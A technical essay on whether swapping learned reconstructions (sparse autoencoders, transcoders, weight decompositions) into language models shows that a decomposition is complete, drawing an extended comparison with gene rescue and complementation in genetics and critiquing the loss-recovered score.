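# Functional replacement tests: when swapping in a learned reconstruction shows that a decomposition of a neural network is complete

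## What a replacement test does and what it is meant to show

A functional replacement test checks an explanation of a neural network. Researchers describe part of a trained network as a combination of simpler parts, build a working substitute from those parts, and run the network with the substitute in place of the original. If the network still performs its task, they count that in favour of the description. The test is now a routine way to evaluate methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a network has learned, but it is much less clear how much a good result proves.

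### The network and its loss

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model has a stack of layers, and at each position in the text it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the values in this list. The numbers that the network computes on a given input are called its activations. A typical layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP computes the outputs of thousands of simple units, called neurons, and adds a weighted sum of them to the residual stream.

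The usual measure of prediction is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a body of text. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and lower is better. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) studies a small four-layer model with a loss of 2.71 nats, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in fifteen. A loss of 3.02 nats, which comes up below, is equivalent to about one in twenty.

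Ablating a component means removing its contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value over many inputs. The resulting rise in loss shows how much the model depended on the component.

Researchers began to train decompositions, which describe a network or part of one as a combination of simpler parts, few of which are active on any one input. They did this instead of using neurons as the parts because, as Anthropic (2023) explained, many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, add that the field also moved on from neurons because representations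 seemed to change from layer to layer and facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. They now doubt all three reasons. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

### Four kinds of decomposition

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one site in the model. It rewrites an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few learned directions and rebuilds the activation from them. In the form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives it, with shorter symbols and the decoder written out:

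$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c}$$

Training sets the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $\mathbf{f}$ holds one number for each, most of them zero. The function $\sigma$ is something simple such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises

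$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1,$$

the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in $\mathbf{f}$, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between the two. The penalty has a side effect, which *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes: it also shrinks the entries that ought to be active, at a cost in fidelity. Some SAEs therefore just keep a fixed number of the largest entries. To give an idea of scale, the SAEs in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have 16,384 directions, with about 32 active per token, for activations of 768 numbers in the small model GPT-2.

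A transcoder has nearly the same equations and a different target. It takes an MLP's input and predicts that MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$\text{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = D\,\text{ReLU}(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}) + \mathbf{c}$$

and train it on $\|\text{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \text{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2$ plus the same kind of penalty. The result is itself an MLP, much wider than the original and mostly silent on any given input.

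In a cross-layer transcoder, each part reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer 10's output is therefore a sum of contributions from parts at layers 1 to 10. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained such transcoders with up to 10 million parts for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

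Weight decomposition splits up a network's weights, the fixed numbers that training produced, rather than its activations. Braun and Sharkey's group writes each weight matrix as a sum of matrices that each respond to one input direction and produce output along one direction, plus a small remainder. A second network predicts which of these pieces matter at each token. In the four-layer model, about 10,000 pieces had any effect, and on average 205 mattered at a given token.

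### One splice, step by step

To splice a network is to run it with one of its internal signals or components replaced by a reconstruction. With an SAE or a single transcoder the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the untouched network on text that played no part in training the decomposition, and record its loss and its output probabilities.
2. Run it again on the same text, but only as far as the chosen site. Up to here everything is original.
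3. Compute the reconstruction. An SAE takes the activation at the site; a transcoder takes the input of the MLP that it replaces.
4. Put the reconstruction where the original signal was, at every position in the text. The original goes, and with it the error, meaning whatever the reconstruction failed to capture.
5. Run the remaining layers with their weights unchanged, and compare the outputs with those from step 1.

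The weights in step 5 stay unchanged because the later layers, if they could retrain, might adapt to a bad reconstruction, and the test would then measure their adaptability. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) treats the spliced network as a model in its own right, a proxy for the original. This view is useful because researchers observe the proxy's behaviour.

Dunefsky and colleagues ran the procedure on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, using 3.2 million tokens of web text. As a worst case, they also recorded the loss with the MLP's output replaced by its mean. Other researchers replace the output with zero, and many combine the three losses into one fraction, called loss recovered, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does.

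### What comes out and what goes in

"We replaced part of the model and it still worked" can describe quite different experiments.

| Method | What the researcher removes | What goes in its place | Input to the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the residual stream | The whole running total after one layer | Its reconstruction | That same running total |
| SAE on an MLP's output | The output of one MLP | Its reconstruction | That same output |
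| Transcoder | One MLP | A wider, sparser MLP | The input of the old MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder, full replacement | All the MLPs | For each layer, the sum of the parts that write to it | The stream at that layer and all earlier ones |
| Cross-layer transcoder, local replacement | All the MLPs, for one prompt | The same sum plus the recorded error | As above, with attention patterns frozen |
| Weight decomposition | The pieces that seem unimportant at that token | Nothing, or a fraction of those pieces | The ordinary input of the weight matrix |

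An SAE takes as input the same activation that it replaces. Suppose a model is adding 36 and 59, and that by some middle layer the activation already encodes 95. The SAE compresses that activation into a few parts and then reconstructs it. If the model still answers correctly, the compression lost little. The experiment doesn't test how the earlier layers arrived at 95, because the original layers did the adding. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, describes this as modelling representation, where "much can be forgiven", and contrasts it with modelling computation.

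A transcoder models the computation of the MLP it replaces, so if the MLP did part of a sum, the transcoder has to do that part itself, from the layer's input. This makes a pass more impressive, but the transcoder may do the sum differently from the MLP. Olah built a toy case in which a transcoder memorises an input that the original layer handles by a general rule. He also argues that the divergence should be limited because each transcoder has to match the original at the end of every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that agreed on the contents of memory after every step would more or less have to be the same algorithm. This limit is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to much later layers, so a chain of steps in the original may become a single step in the substitute.

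The difficulty of the test also depends on how much of the network stays in place. When Dunefsky and colleagues replace one MLP, the residual stream still carries everything that the other layers wrote, which can mask a poor transcoder. An SAE on the residual stream faces a harder test, because all the information about the text that reaches later layers has to pass through its reconstruction. Replacing all the MLPs at once is harder still. From the second layer on, the cross-layer transcoder receives inputs distorted by its own earlier errors, and it never trained on such inputs. For the 18-layer model, the best full replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had picked prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so this is a fairly demanding sample. Attention ran as usual, so a pass would be no evidence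 about how the model computes where to attend.

The local replacement model matches the original model's final output exactly on the prompt being studied, but this match does not test the transcoder. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that the local version adjusts each reconstruction by its error, which preserves the original MLP outputs however bad the transcoder is. Ameisen and colleagues use the local model to trace how parts affect one another, and they state that the match does not guarantee a shared mechanism. To test for one, they perturb both models and check whether the effects agree.

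A weight decomposition can also pass a replacement test trivially. The pieces and the remainder add up to the original weights by definition, so switching everything on reproduces the original network. Dropping only the remainder raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.72, which shows that the remainder is small. The informative runs switch pieces off. When Braun and colleagues kept only the pieces with a predicted importance above one half, the loss rose to 3.02.

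### Four claims that a pass might support

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds small numbers by several routes at once. Some parts of the model respond to the last digits, so that a 6 and a 9 give a sum ending in 5, while others compute the rough size of the answer. If a researcher decomposes the layers involved and splices in the reconstruction, and the model still answers 95 in the earlier addition example, the researcher might conclude any of four things.

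The weakest conclusion is that the reconstruction preserves the information the later layers need. This can mean either that a new decoder could be trained to extract that information, or that the model's own later layers can use it with their existing weights. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves results about decoders refitted to the reconstruction, and warns that these results do not carry over to the model's frozen weights. A splice directly tests whether the model's own later layers can use the information, but only on the text in the test. An SAE could lose all the information the model uses to process Portuguese and still do very well on English.

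Sufficiency is the stronger claim that the named parts produce the behaviour when run alone. In this example, the last-digit parts and the rough-size parts would give 95 with everything else in those layers switched off.

A decomposition is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the behaviour. Parts can easily be sufficient to reproduce the behaviour without being complete. For example, if the model also has a memorised table of common sums that usually agrees with the other two routes, a decomposition without the table may still give 95 every time. Braun and colleagues found a real case in which six pieces were enough to make their model predict "her" after "The princess lost", although the model's own computation of that word used many more.

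Mechanistic faithfulness concerns whether a substitute follows the same steps as the original model. A substitute that added the units, carried the one and then added the tens would get every sum right, but it would be a false account of how Haiku adds. An account can also be faithful but badly incomplete, for example if it describes the last-digit route correctly but omits the others.

### The argument from a pass

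People seldom write out the reasoning that leads from a successful splice to a complete decomposition. Written out, it would run:

1. If a decomposition is complete, the network will behave as before when it runs on the reconstruction.
2. The network behaves as before when it runs on this reconstruction.
3. Therefore this decomposition is complete.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Logicians call the mistake affirming the consequent: everyone with influenza has a fever, this patient has a fever, and the patient may still have malaria. The first premise does license the reverse inference, from a failed splice to a faulty decomposition, and this is how Braun and colleagues use it. They treat good reconstruction as a necessary condition for faithfulness, and say explicitly that it is not a sufficient one. (Even the reverse inference needs some slack. Real reconstructions are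 approximate, and when researchers replace many layers at once, small errors can pile up into a failure although no part is missing.)

To get from a pass to completeness, then, a researcher needs a further premise: an incomplete or wrong decomposition would probably have failed. With it the argument is no longer a deduction, but it becomes a respectable piece of evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

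$$\frac{P(\text{complete}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{incomplete}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{complete})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{incomplete})}\times\frac{P(\text{complete})}{P(\text{incomplete})}$$

Suppose a complete decomposition passes the test 95% of the time. If incomplete ones pass 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of completeness by 19. If they pass 90% of the time, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, and the experiment is hardly worth running. Improving the reconstruction changes this multiplier very little. It depends mainly on how often incomplete decompositions pass, which a replacement test alone can't estimate. Geneticists face the same problem when they put a working gene back into a mutant and the lost trait returns.

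The denominator also changes with the claim. An SAE that destroyed information the later layers need would very likely raise the loss, so a pass is good evidence that the information survived. A decomposition that omits a redundant route, like the table of sums above, would very likely pass, because the output doesn't suffer when a redundant route is missing. The same experiment can therefore be strong evidence for the first of the four claims and almost none for completeness.

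### The decomposition that always passes

Decomposing a network into its own neurons gets a perfect score on every replacement test. An MLP's output is by construction a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, plus a constant, so those activations reconstruct it exactly. This explains nothing, because the parts are the ones the researcher started with and a great many of them are active at once.

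Braun and colleagues give two more cases. The first treats the entire network as a single part, which is active on every input. The second has a separate part for each input in the data, built to produce the right output on that input and switched off on all others. This is a lookup table, and one can write it down without looking inside the network. All of these decompositions reconstruct the output perfectly on the data, but none is simple. Too many neurons are active at a time, the single part contains too much machinery, and the lookup table needs too many parts overall.

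Researchers therefore report fidelity together with some count of parts. Dunefsky and colleagues trained many transcoders and SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and plotted loss against the average number of active parts to compare the two methods at equal sparsity. The transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues for going back to neurons, on the grounds that the network's own units are interpretable and that training a second model to untangle them is mostly unnecessary. Perfect reconstruction can't support this argument, because a network's own neurons reproduce it trivially. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides other evidence. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a 35-billion-parameter model raised the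 loss by only 2.9%. The study also used a language model to simulate individual neurons' activations from short written descriptions alone. For strong activations, substituting the simulated values undid 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This replacement test is more demanding than putting the original neurons back, because the substituted values come from an English description.

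The count of parts is also open to dispute. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models get larger, while the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues have on the order of a hundred active parts per token but are much less faithful to the original model. Which account is simpler depends on how complicated one part may be, and the field has no agreed unit for that. Braun and colleagues compared their pieces with transcoders under three definitions of sparsity, and they list a general measure of a part's computational simplicity as an open problem.

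## Complementation and rescue in genetics, and how far the comparison holds

Geneticists have long repaired mutant organisms, and they have learned a good deal about how a repair can mislead. They use the word "complementation" for two different experiments. In a complementation test, they cross two mutants to find out whether both have a fault in the same gene. In a rescue, they put a working gene into a mutant to find out whether the lack of that gene caused its defect. *Using genetics to understand biology* (Nurse and Hayles, 2019) uses the word for both. Splicing a reconstruction into a network resembles a rescue and has little to do with the complementation test.

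### Crossing two mutants

Most animals and plants have two copies of each gene, one from each parent. A mutation is recessive if one working copy of the gene is enough to prevent the defect, so only organisms with two faulty copies show it. The normal form of the organism is called the wild type.

Suppose a geneticist has two strains of fruit fly with white eyes, where wild-type flies have red ones. Flies need two genes, A and B, to make the red pigment, and a fly with no working copy of A, or none of B, has white eyes. The strains look identical, but a cross between them will show whether the same gene is at fault in both. With capital letters for working copies and small letters for faulty ones, the possible results are:

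1. The faults are in different genes. One strain is $aa\,BB$ and the other is $AA\,bb$. Each offspring gets $a$ and $B$ from one parent and $A$ and $b$ from the other, which makes it $Aa\,Bb$. It has a working copy of each gene, so its eyes are red. Geneticists say that the mutations complement each other.
2. The faults are in the same gene. One strain is $a_1a_1\,BB$ and the other is $a_2a_2\,BB$, where the numbers stand for two different mutations in gene A. Each offspring is $a_1a_2\,BB$. It has no working copy of A, so its eyes are white, and the mutations fail to complement.

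The geneticist learns this without knowing what either gene does or where it lies on the chromosomes, so the test is useful for sorting large collections of mutants. Nurse and Hayles describe a search for mutants of fission yeast, a single-celled fungus, that could grow but not divide. Complementation tests sorted the first 27 mutants into 14 genes, and a second search found 59 more mutants and ten more genes.

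In the 1950s, Seymour Benzer used a stricter version, the cis-trans test, to define the gene in his work with viruses that infect bacteria. The test compares two arrangements of the same pair of mutations. In the cis arrangement, both mutations are on one chromosome and its partner is intact, while in the trans arrangement, each chromosome has one mutation. If the mutations are in different genes, both arrangements leave a working copy of each gene, and the organisms look alike. If they are in the same gene, the cis arrangement leaves one intact copy and the trans arrangement leaves none, so only the trans arrangement produces the defect. Benzer named the stretch of DNA that behaves as a unit in this test the cistron, and many biologists now treat "cistron" and "gene" as synonyms.

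Neural network researchers have little use for such a cross, because it is used to sort faults whose locations are unknown, and someone who ablates a component already knows which one it was.

### When the cross misleads

Two mutations in the same gene sometimes complement each other. Many proteins consist of several copies of one chain, and copies with faults in different places can combine into a protein that partly works. A gene's product may also have two functions, and each mutation may disrupt a different one. Offspring with both mutations usually fall between the mutant and the wild type, and a geneticist who mistakes them for normal will wrongly conclude that the mutations are in two different genes.

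The opposite mistake, counting two genes as one, is less common. It can happen when mutations in two different genes fail to complement because the genes' products depend closely on each other. Benzer's comparison of the cis and trans arrangements helps detect this, because if the genes are different, the defect should appear in both.

Dominant mutations make the simple cross useless. A dominant mutation causes the defect even beside a working copy of the gene, so the offspring have the defect whichever gene the other parent's mutation is in. Paul Nurse came across such a mutation while looking for yeast cells that divide when they are unusually small. Nearly 50 mutants in a row had faults in a single gene, *wee1*. In his Nobel lecture, *Cyclin Dependent Kinases and Cell Cycle Control* (2001), Nurse explains that the next mutant was dominant and that mapping placed its mutation in *cdc2*,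 a gene already known to be necessary for division.

These exceptions all arise because the reasoning behind the cross treats genes as independent items that either work or don't, but gene products bind to each other, share tasks and come in different amounts. The parts of a neural network interact at least as much.

### Putting a gene back

A rescue starts from a mutant that lacks a known gene and has a defect. The missing gene may have caused the defect, but so may other damage from the deletion procedure or an unnoticed mutation the organism already had. Restoring the gene distinguishes these possibilities, because a defect with another cause should persist. *Inter-Species Rescue of Mutant Phenotype* (Ecovoiu, Ratiu and colleagues, 2022), a review of such experiments in fruit flies, gives this as the reason for rescuing a fly with the fly's own gene.

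For example, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Calcineurin regulates morphological development, stress responses and virulence in Fonsecaea monophora*, studied a fungus that causes a chronic skin infection. They deleted the gene for each of the two subunits of the enzyme calcineurin in turn. Wild-type colonies are dark green and fluffy, but the mutants formed black colonies without the fluff. The mutants also grew more slowly, made fewer spores, caused milder infections in mice and were more sensitive to antifungal drugs.

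Li and colleagues then put each gene back into the mutant that lacked it. They confirmed that the restored genes were active at the wild-type level, which matters because a gene that stays silent can't repair anything, and its failure would mean little. They looked at several traits: the colonies were green and fluffy again, growth was back to normal, and the cells under the microscope were indistinguishable from the wild type. They also compared the repaired strains with the wild type as well as with the mutants. An improvement on the mutant would have shown that the gene does something, but only the comparison with the wild type could show that the repair was complete. (A partial rescue raises questions of its own, which come up later.)

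They concluded that the loss of the calcineurin genes, rather than some secondary mutation, had caused the defects. This is convincing for growth and form, but it is an extrapolation for virulence and drug resistance, because the mouse and drug tests included only the wild type and the mutants. The extrapolation is reasonable, since a fungus that grows poorly will probably also infect poorly, but these tests would not have revealed a hidden mutation that affected only virulence.

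Their methods also don't describe a strain that received the carrier DNA without the gene. Geneticists call this control the empty vector, and it shows whether the procedure or the carrier itself produces the recovery. *Identification of the C. elegans anaphase promoting complex subunit Cdc26* reports an experiment with this control. Yeast cells without the gene *CDC26* can't multiply at 37°C. A gene from a nematode worm restored their growth, and the empty vector did not. The yeast's own *CDC26* served as a positive control. The researchers also put the worm gene into yeast that lacked a different subunit of the same protein complex, where it had no effect. The worm gene therefore replaced the function of *CDC26* rather than improving the growth of ailing yeast in general.

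### The right trait by another route

Even with good controls, a trait can return although the researcher has not replaced the missing function. Geneticists call a second mutation that cancels the effect of the first a suppressor. The virus T4, for example, needs tail fibres and base plates in the right proportion. A mutant that makes a tenth of the normal number of tail fibres produces few or no viable viruses. A further mutation that cuts the number of base plates to a tenth can restore viable viruses because the two parts are back in proportion. Something similar could happen when researchers replace many layers of a network at once. An error in one reconstruction could offset an error in another, and the final loss would then understate how inaccurate each reconstruction is.

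Extra copies of a different gene can have the same effect. Ecovoiu and colleagues describe flies without a working *parkin* gene, which move badly and lose neurons and muscle. Large amounts of the protein made by the human gene *Fbxo7* significantly improved all of these traits. Like the *parkin* protein, it seems to help maintain mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. A researcher who found *Fbxo7* by screening for anything that repairs these flies, and took the repair as proof of identity, would mistake it for *parkin*.

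Measuring more traits can help avoid mistaking a partial substitute for a complete one. Flies that lack a gene called *TBPH* have short lives and climb poorly, and overexpressing another fly gene, *caz*, fully corrects both problems. But it does not correct the defects in how mitochondria move inside their neurons or in how their larvae crawl. Tests of lifespan and climbing alone would have missed these differences.

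The inference can also fail in the other direction. In *Ablation of an Ovarian Tumor Family Deubiquitinase Exposes the Underlying Regulation* (2017), Dhara, Baptista and colleagues deleted the gene *TgOTUD3A* from *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite whose mother cells normally form two daughters. Among mothers with developing daughters, 6.6% of wild-type cells had three, compared with 14.5% of cells without the gene. The researchers then restored the gene at its original position, under its own control sequence. One restored line made nearly the normal amount of protein and another made more than normal, but extra daughters remained as common in both lines as in the mutant.

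Dhara and colleagues looked for a hidden mutation by sequencing the genomes of the parent strain, two independently made mutants and one of the restored lines. They found 260 differences that the mutants and the restored line shared and the parent lacked. Only 15 of these were in protein-coding sequences, and none looked like a credible cause. They left differences outside the coding sequences out of this final comparison, so they could have missed a mutation in a regulatory region. They prefer the explanation that the parasite had adapted to the loss of the gene. Two close relatives of the missing gene had become about ten times as active and a third about three times, and all three stayed that way after the gene was restored. If they are right, losing the gene did cause the change, even though restoring it did not reverse the change.

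This particular problem doesn't carry over to networks, because a network with fixed weights can't adapt to an ablation.

### A human gene in a yeast cell

A learned reconstruction is a different object that has to perform the original component's function, so the closest experiment in genetics is replacing a gene in one species with its counterpart from another.

The classic case concerns *cdc2*, the yeast gene from the story of the discarded plate. Melanie Lee, in Nurse's laboratory, wanted to know whether humans have an equivalent. She first searched for human genes with a similar structure and found many protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. But humans have at least 500 of those, and she couldn't tell which one was the counterpart. Lee and Nurse (1987), in *Complementation used to clone a human homologue*, therefore searched by function. They took yeast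 whose *cdc2* stops working at high temperature, introduced a large collection of human genes, and selected the cells that could still divide at that temperature.

Some of the yeast cells did divide. Nurse recalls that the laboratory then spent a tense month or so ruling out less interesting explanations. The human gene encoded a protein 63% identical to the yeast one, and it could fully substitute for the faulty yeast gene despite 1,000 to 1,500 million years of separate evolution. The experiment also had a built-in control. Yeast cells sometimes lose the small ring of DNA carrying the human gene, and the cells that lost it grew long and stopped dividing.

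The result was strong evidence that yeast and humans control cell division in a similar way, but weaker evidence about what the human gene does in a human. In fission yeast, *cdc2* acts twice, before the cell copies its DNA and again before it divides. Lee and Nurse speculated that the human gene might also act at both points. Later work showed that animals use a different enzyme of the same family at each point, so the human gene could do more in yeast than it does in humans.

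CDK2, one of those other human enzymes, shows that the result can also depend on the host. Baker's yeast has its own version of *cdc2*, called *CDC28*, and either human gene, *CDC2* or *CDK2*, can keep the yeast alive without it. In fission yeast, *CDK2* fails under conditions in which human *CDC2* works. The test in fission yeast therefore distinguishes two genes with different roles in human cells, which the test in baker's yeast doesn't.

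Geneticists have since tried such replacements on a large scale. Baker's yeast shares more than 2,000 genes with humans, about 30% of its genome, according to *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution*. In 2015 one group reported on 414 genes without which the yeast can't grow, each with a single human counterpart. They first checked that losing the yeast gene caused a strong growth defect, since otherwise there would have been nothing to repair. The human gene worked in 176 cases, or 43%, and the share rose to 47% when they included earlier published results. Some figures from the project are useful for anyone who wants to interpret a replacement:

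| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Previously reported replacements that the assays also detected | 72% |
| Human genes that were toxic to the yeast at the first dose | 73 |
| Toxic genes that the researchers could test after lowering the dose | 66 |
| Successful replacements in the pathway that makes sterols (fatty molecules such as cholesterol) | 17 of 19 |
| Successful replacements among the tested genes of three large protein complexes | 0 of 13 |
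| Successful replacements in the proteasome, which breaks down proteins | 21 of 28 |

The assays missed more than a quarter of the known replacements, so a single failure is weak evidence that a replacement does not work. For most pairs, those that shared 20% to 50% of their sequence, similarity between the two proteins predicted success poorly. The gene's pathway or complex predicted it much better. A substitute has to work with the other proteins there, and this is easier in some pathways and complexes than in others.

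The replacement did not have to resemble the original either. The human enzyme PMVK carries out the same reaction as the yeast enzyme Erg8 and can replace a faulty version of it, although the two have no common ancestry. Someone who knew PMVK's complete structure would know which reaction Erg8 performs but almost nothing about Erg8's structure.

The most instructive case is β2, one of several components of the proteasome that cut proteins. Human β2 cannot replace the yeast version, but the researchers found that changing a single amino acid in it allowed the yeast to grow. When they then disabled the altered version's cutting site, the yeast still grew. Yeast can live without β2's cutting activity provided that the proteasome assembles and its other cutting components work. Growth therefore showed that the substitute fitted into the proteasome, but not that it cut proteins.

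What a replacement can prove also depends on the trait measured. Flies without their own *Sod1* gene move badly and die early. Normal human *SOD1* rescues them fully, but three versions that cause the nerve disease ALS do not, so the test separates good substitutes from bad ones. In flies without *TBPH*, however, an ALS-linked version of the human counterpart restored the movement of mitochondria. Ecovoiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the variant isn't involved in the disease. The same result would also occur if mitochondrial movement in flies doesn't depend on whatever function the variant impairs.

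Geneticists also use replacement to simplify, and this use is especially close to interpretability research. Fission yeast uses four different complexes of Cdc2 with partner proteins in its ordinary cell cycle, and six in the divisions that produce spores. Nurse and Hayles report that a single complex can replace them all. They infer that orderly division can come from the rise and fall of one activity, and that a series of qualitatively different complexes does not drive it. The replacement directly supports the claim that one complex can be enough, but cells with only one complex can't show whether wild-type cells use the differences between their complexes.

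### From genes to networks

The main terms carry over as follows.

| Genetics | Neural networks | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout of a gene | Ablation of a component | A knockout can cause unintended damage or lasting adaptation |
| Gene from another species | Learned reconstruction | Training fits the reconstruction to the part that it replaces |
| Trait, such as growth | Loss, or behaviour on a task | Loss is an average over many behaviours |
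| Wild type | Original network | Wild-type organisms vary, while the original network is a fixed reference |
| Empty vector | Random baseline | An empty vector supplies no gene, while a random decomposition can still pass on information |
| Known faulty version of a gene | Deliberately damaged reconstruction | The researcher has to decide what to damage |
| The organism's own gene, put back | The original activation, put back | The network always recovers exactly |

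Geneticists return an organism's own gene to rule out hidden damage. This ordinary rescue has no useful counterpart in neural networks, because an ablation leaves no hidden damage and restoring the original activation always restores the network's behavior. Splicing in a reconstruction is informative only because the reconstruction differs from the original activation.

How much a successful replacement shows depends on how researchers obtained the substitute. Nobody designed the human *CDC2* gene to work in yeast. It had been evolving in another lineage for a billion years, and more than half of the human genes in the large project failed, so its success was surprising, and shared function was a good explanation. A transcoder is trained to match the layer it replaces. Its success on new text is still an achievement, but it is much less surprising, and many flawed transcoders would succeed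 too. The closest genetic parallel is the altered β2, which researchers selected because it let yeast grow, and which could do so even with its cutting site disabled.

The two experiments also differ in how much they replace. Lee and Nurse replaced one yeast gene with one human gene, so they could attribute the result to that gene. A typical reconstruction has thousands of parts, and a splice inserts their combined output, so success can be attributed only to the parts as a whole. Some parts may be useless, or right for the wrong reasons, and the splice alone won't show which. An SAE also copies from the activation it rebuilds, whereas a human gene doesn't copy from the yeast gene it replaces.

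Replacement tests in neural networks are far more sensitive to small losses of function than complementation tests in yeast. A yeast geneticist measures a few traits of each strain after days of growth, while a network researcher can compare outputs on millions of tokens, with exactly the same inputs and everything else unchanged. This added sensitivity does not help detect a difference in mechanism that has no effect on the output.

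### Responsibility and completeness

The most serious problem with the comparison is that a rescue has a different purpose. Geneticists carry one out to learn whether a particular gene was responsible for a particular defect, not to check whether they understand everything the gene does. It would be a poor test of that, because a rescue requires no understanding of the gene. For example, Nurse's group had fully rescued *cdc2* mutants with a piece of yeast DNA by 1982, but published their evidence that the gene encodes a protein kinase in 1986.

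The calcineurin study has the same gap. Restoring the genes brought growth and form back to normal, which shows that their loss was responsible, but not how calcineurin controls growth in this fungus. That remains unknown. In several other fungi, calcineurin acts largely by switching on a protein called CrzA, but when Li and colleagues deleted the gene for what appears to be the same protein, colony form and growth stayed normal. The rescue was therefore complete even though the steps in between were unknown and the natural guess about them was apparently wrong.

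A decomposition has an advantage over an uncharacterised piece of DNA, because researchers have its equations and can list every part that is active on a given input. But that list describes the substitute rather than the original network. Similarly, human PMVK can do the job of Erg8 in yeast, but even its full sequence does not describe Erg8. Treating the parts of a reconstruction as the parts of the network requires separate evidence that the two correspond.

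Geneticists use a different experiment to check whether they have found all the genes involved in a process: they delete the other genes one at a time. Nurse and Hayles report that researchers did this in fission yeast, deleting 4,836 of the 4,914 protein-coding genes known at the time and examining the effect on cell division. They found 513 genes that contribute to the cell cycle, of which 341 were essential, more than double the number geneticists had identified in over 40 years of searching for mutants. Most of the genes with the strongest effects were already known, but even a perfect rescue of a known gene would not have revealed the others.

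Even a systematic search of this kind finds only genes whose loss has a visible effect by itself. Flies can live without *parkin*, though not for long, and without *MTF-1*, a gene that protects them against heavy metals, but they die if they lack both. To find such pairs, geneticists have to remove genes in combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. The roughly 3,600 genes that fission yeast can do without in the laboratory form more than six million pairs. Braun and colleagues split a four-layer language model into about 10,000 pieces, which form about 50 million pairs.

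## Loss recovered and the baseline it depends on

Li and colleagues compared their repaired fungus with both the mutant and the wild type. The most common score for a splice makes the same double comparison. Loss recovered places the spliced network on a scale that runs from the ablated network, at 0%, to the original, at 100%:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

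Loss recovered can also be written as one minus the ratio of the rise in loss from the splice to the rise in loss from ablation. The denominator depends only on the network, the site, the text and the kind of ablation, so a researcher can change the score a great deal without changing the SAE.

Later papers credit the score to Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), who trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One of their three requirements for a useful decomposition was that its parts explain a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the loss. They also reported spending quite some time looking for one easily measured number that would show whether an SAE was working, without finding a satisfactory one. The score became popular anyway, and two papers from 2026, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *Aligned Training*, still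 use it with zero ablation. The second follows the protocol of SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs.

### A high score for a poor splice

Suppose a network has a loss of 2 nats. With an SAE spliced in the loss is 3, and with the site set to zero it is 13. The score is

$$\frac{13-3}{13-2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

The spliced network is far worse than the original, even though it scores 91%. The original's loss of 2 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about one in seven, and the spliced network's loss of 3 to about one in twenty. The score is high because the ablated network's loss is equivalent to one in 440,000, and almost any replacement would score well against that baseline.

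These figures are invented but not exaggerated. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, reports the losses of Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B after zeroing the residual stream at nine sites. The original losses are 2.0 and 2.5 nats, and the ablated losses range from 10.5 to 30.4 nats.

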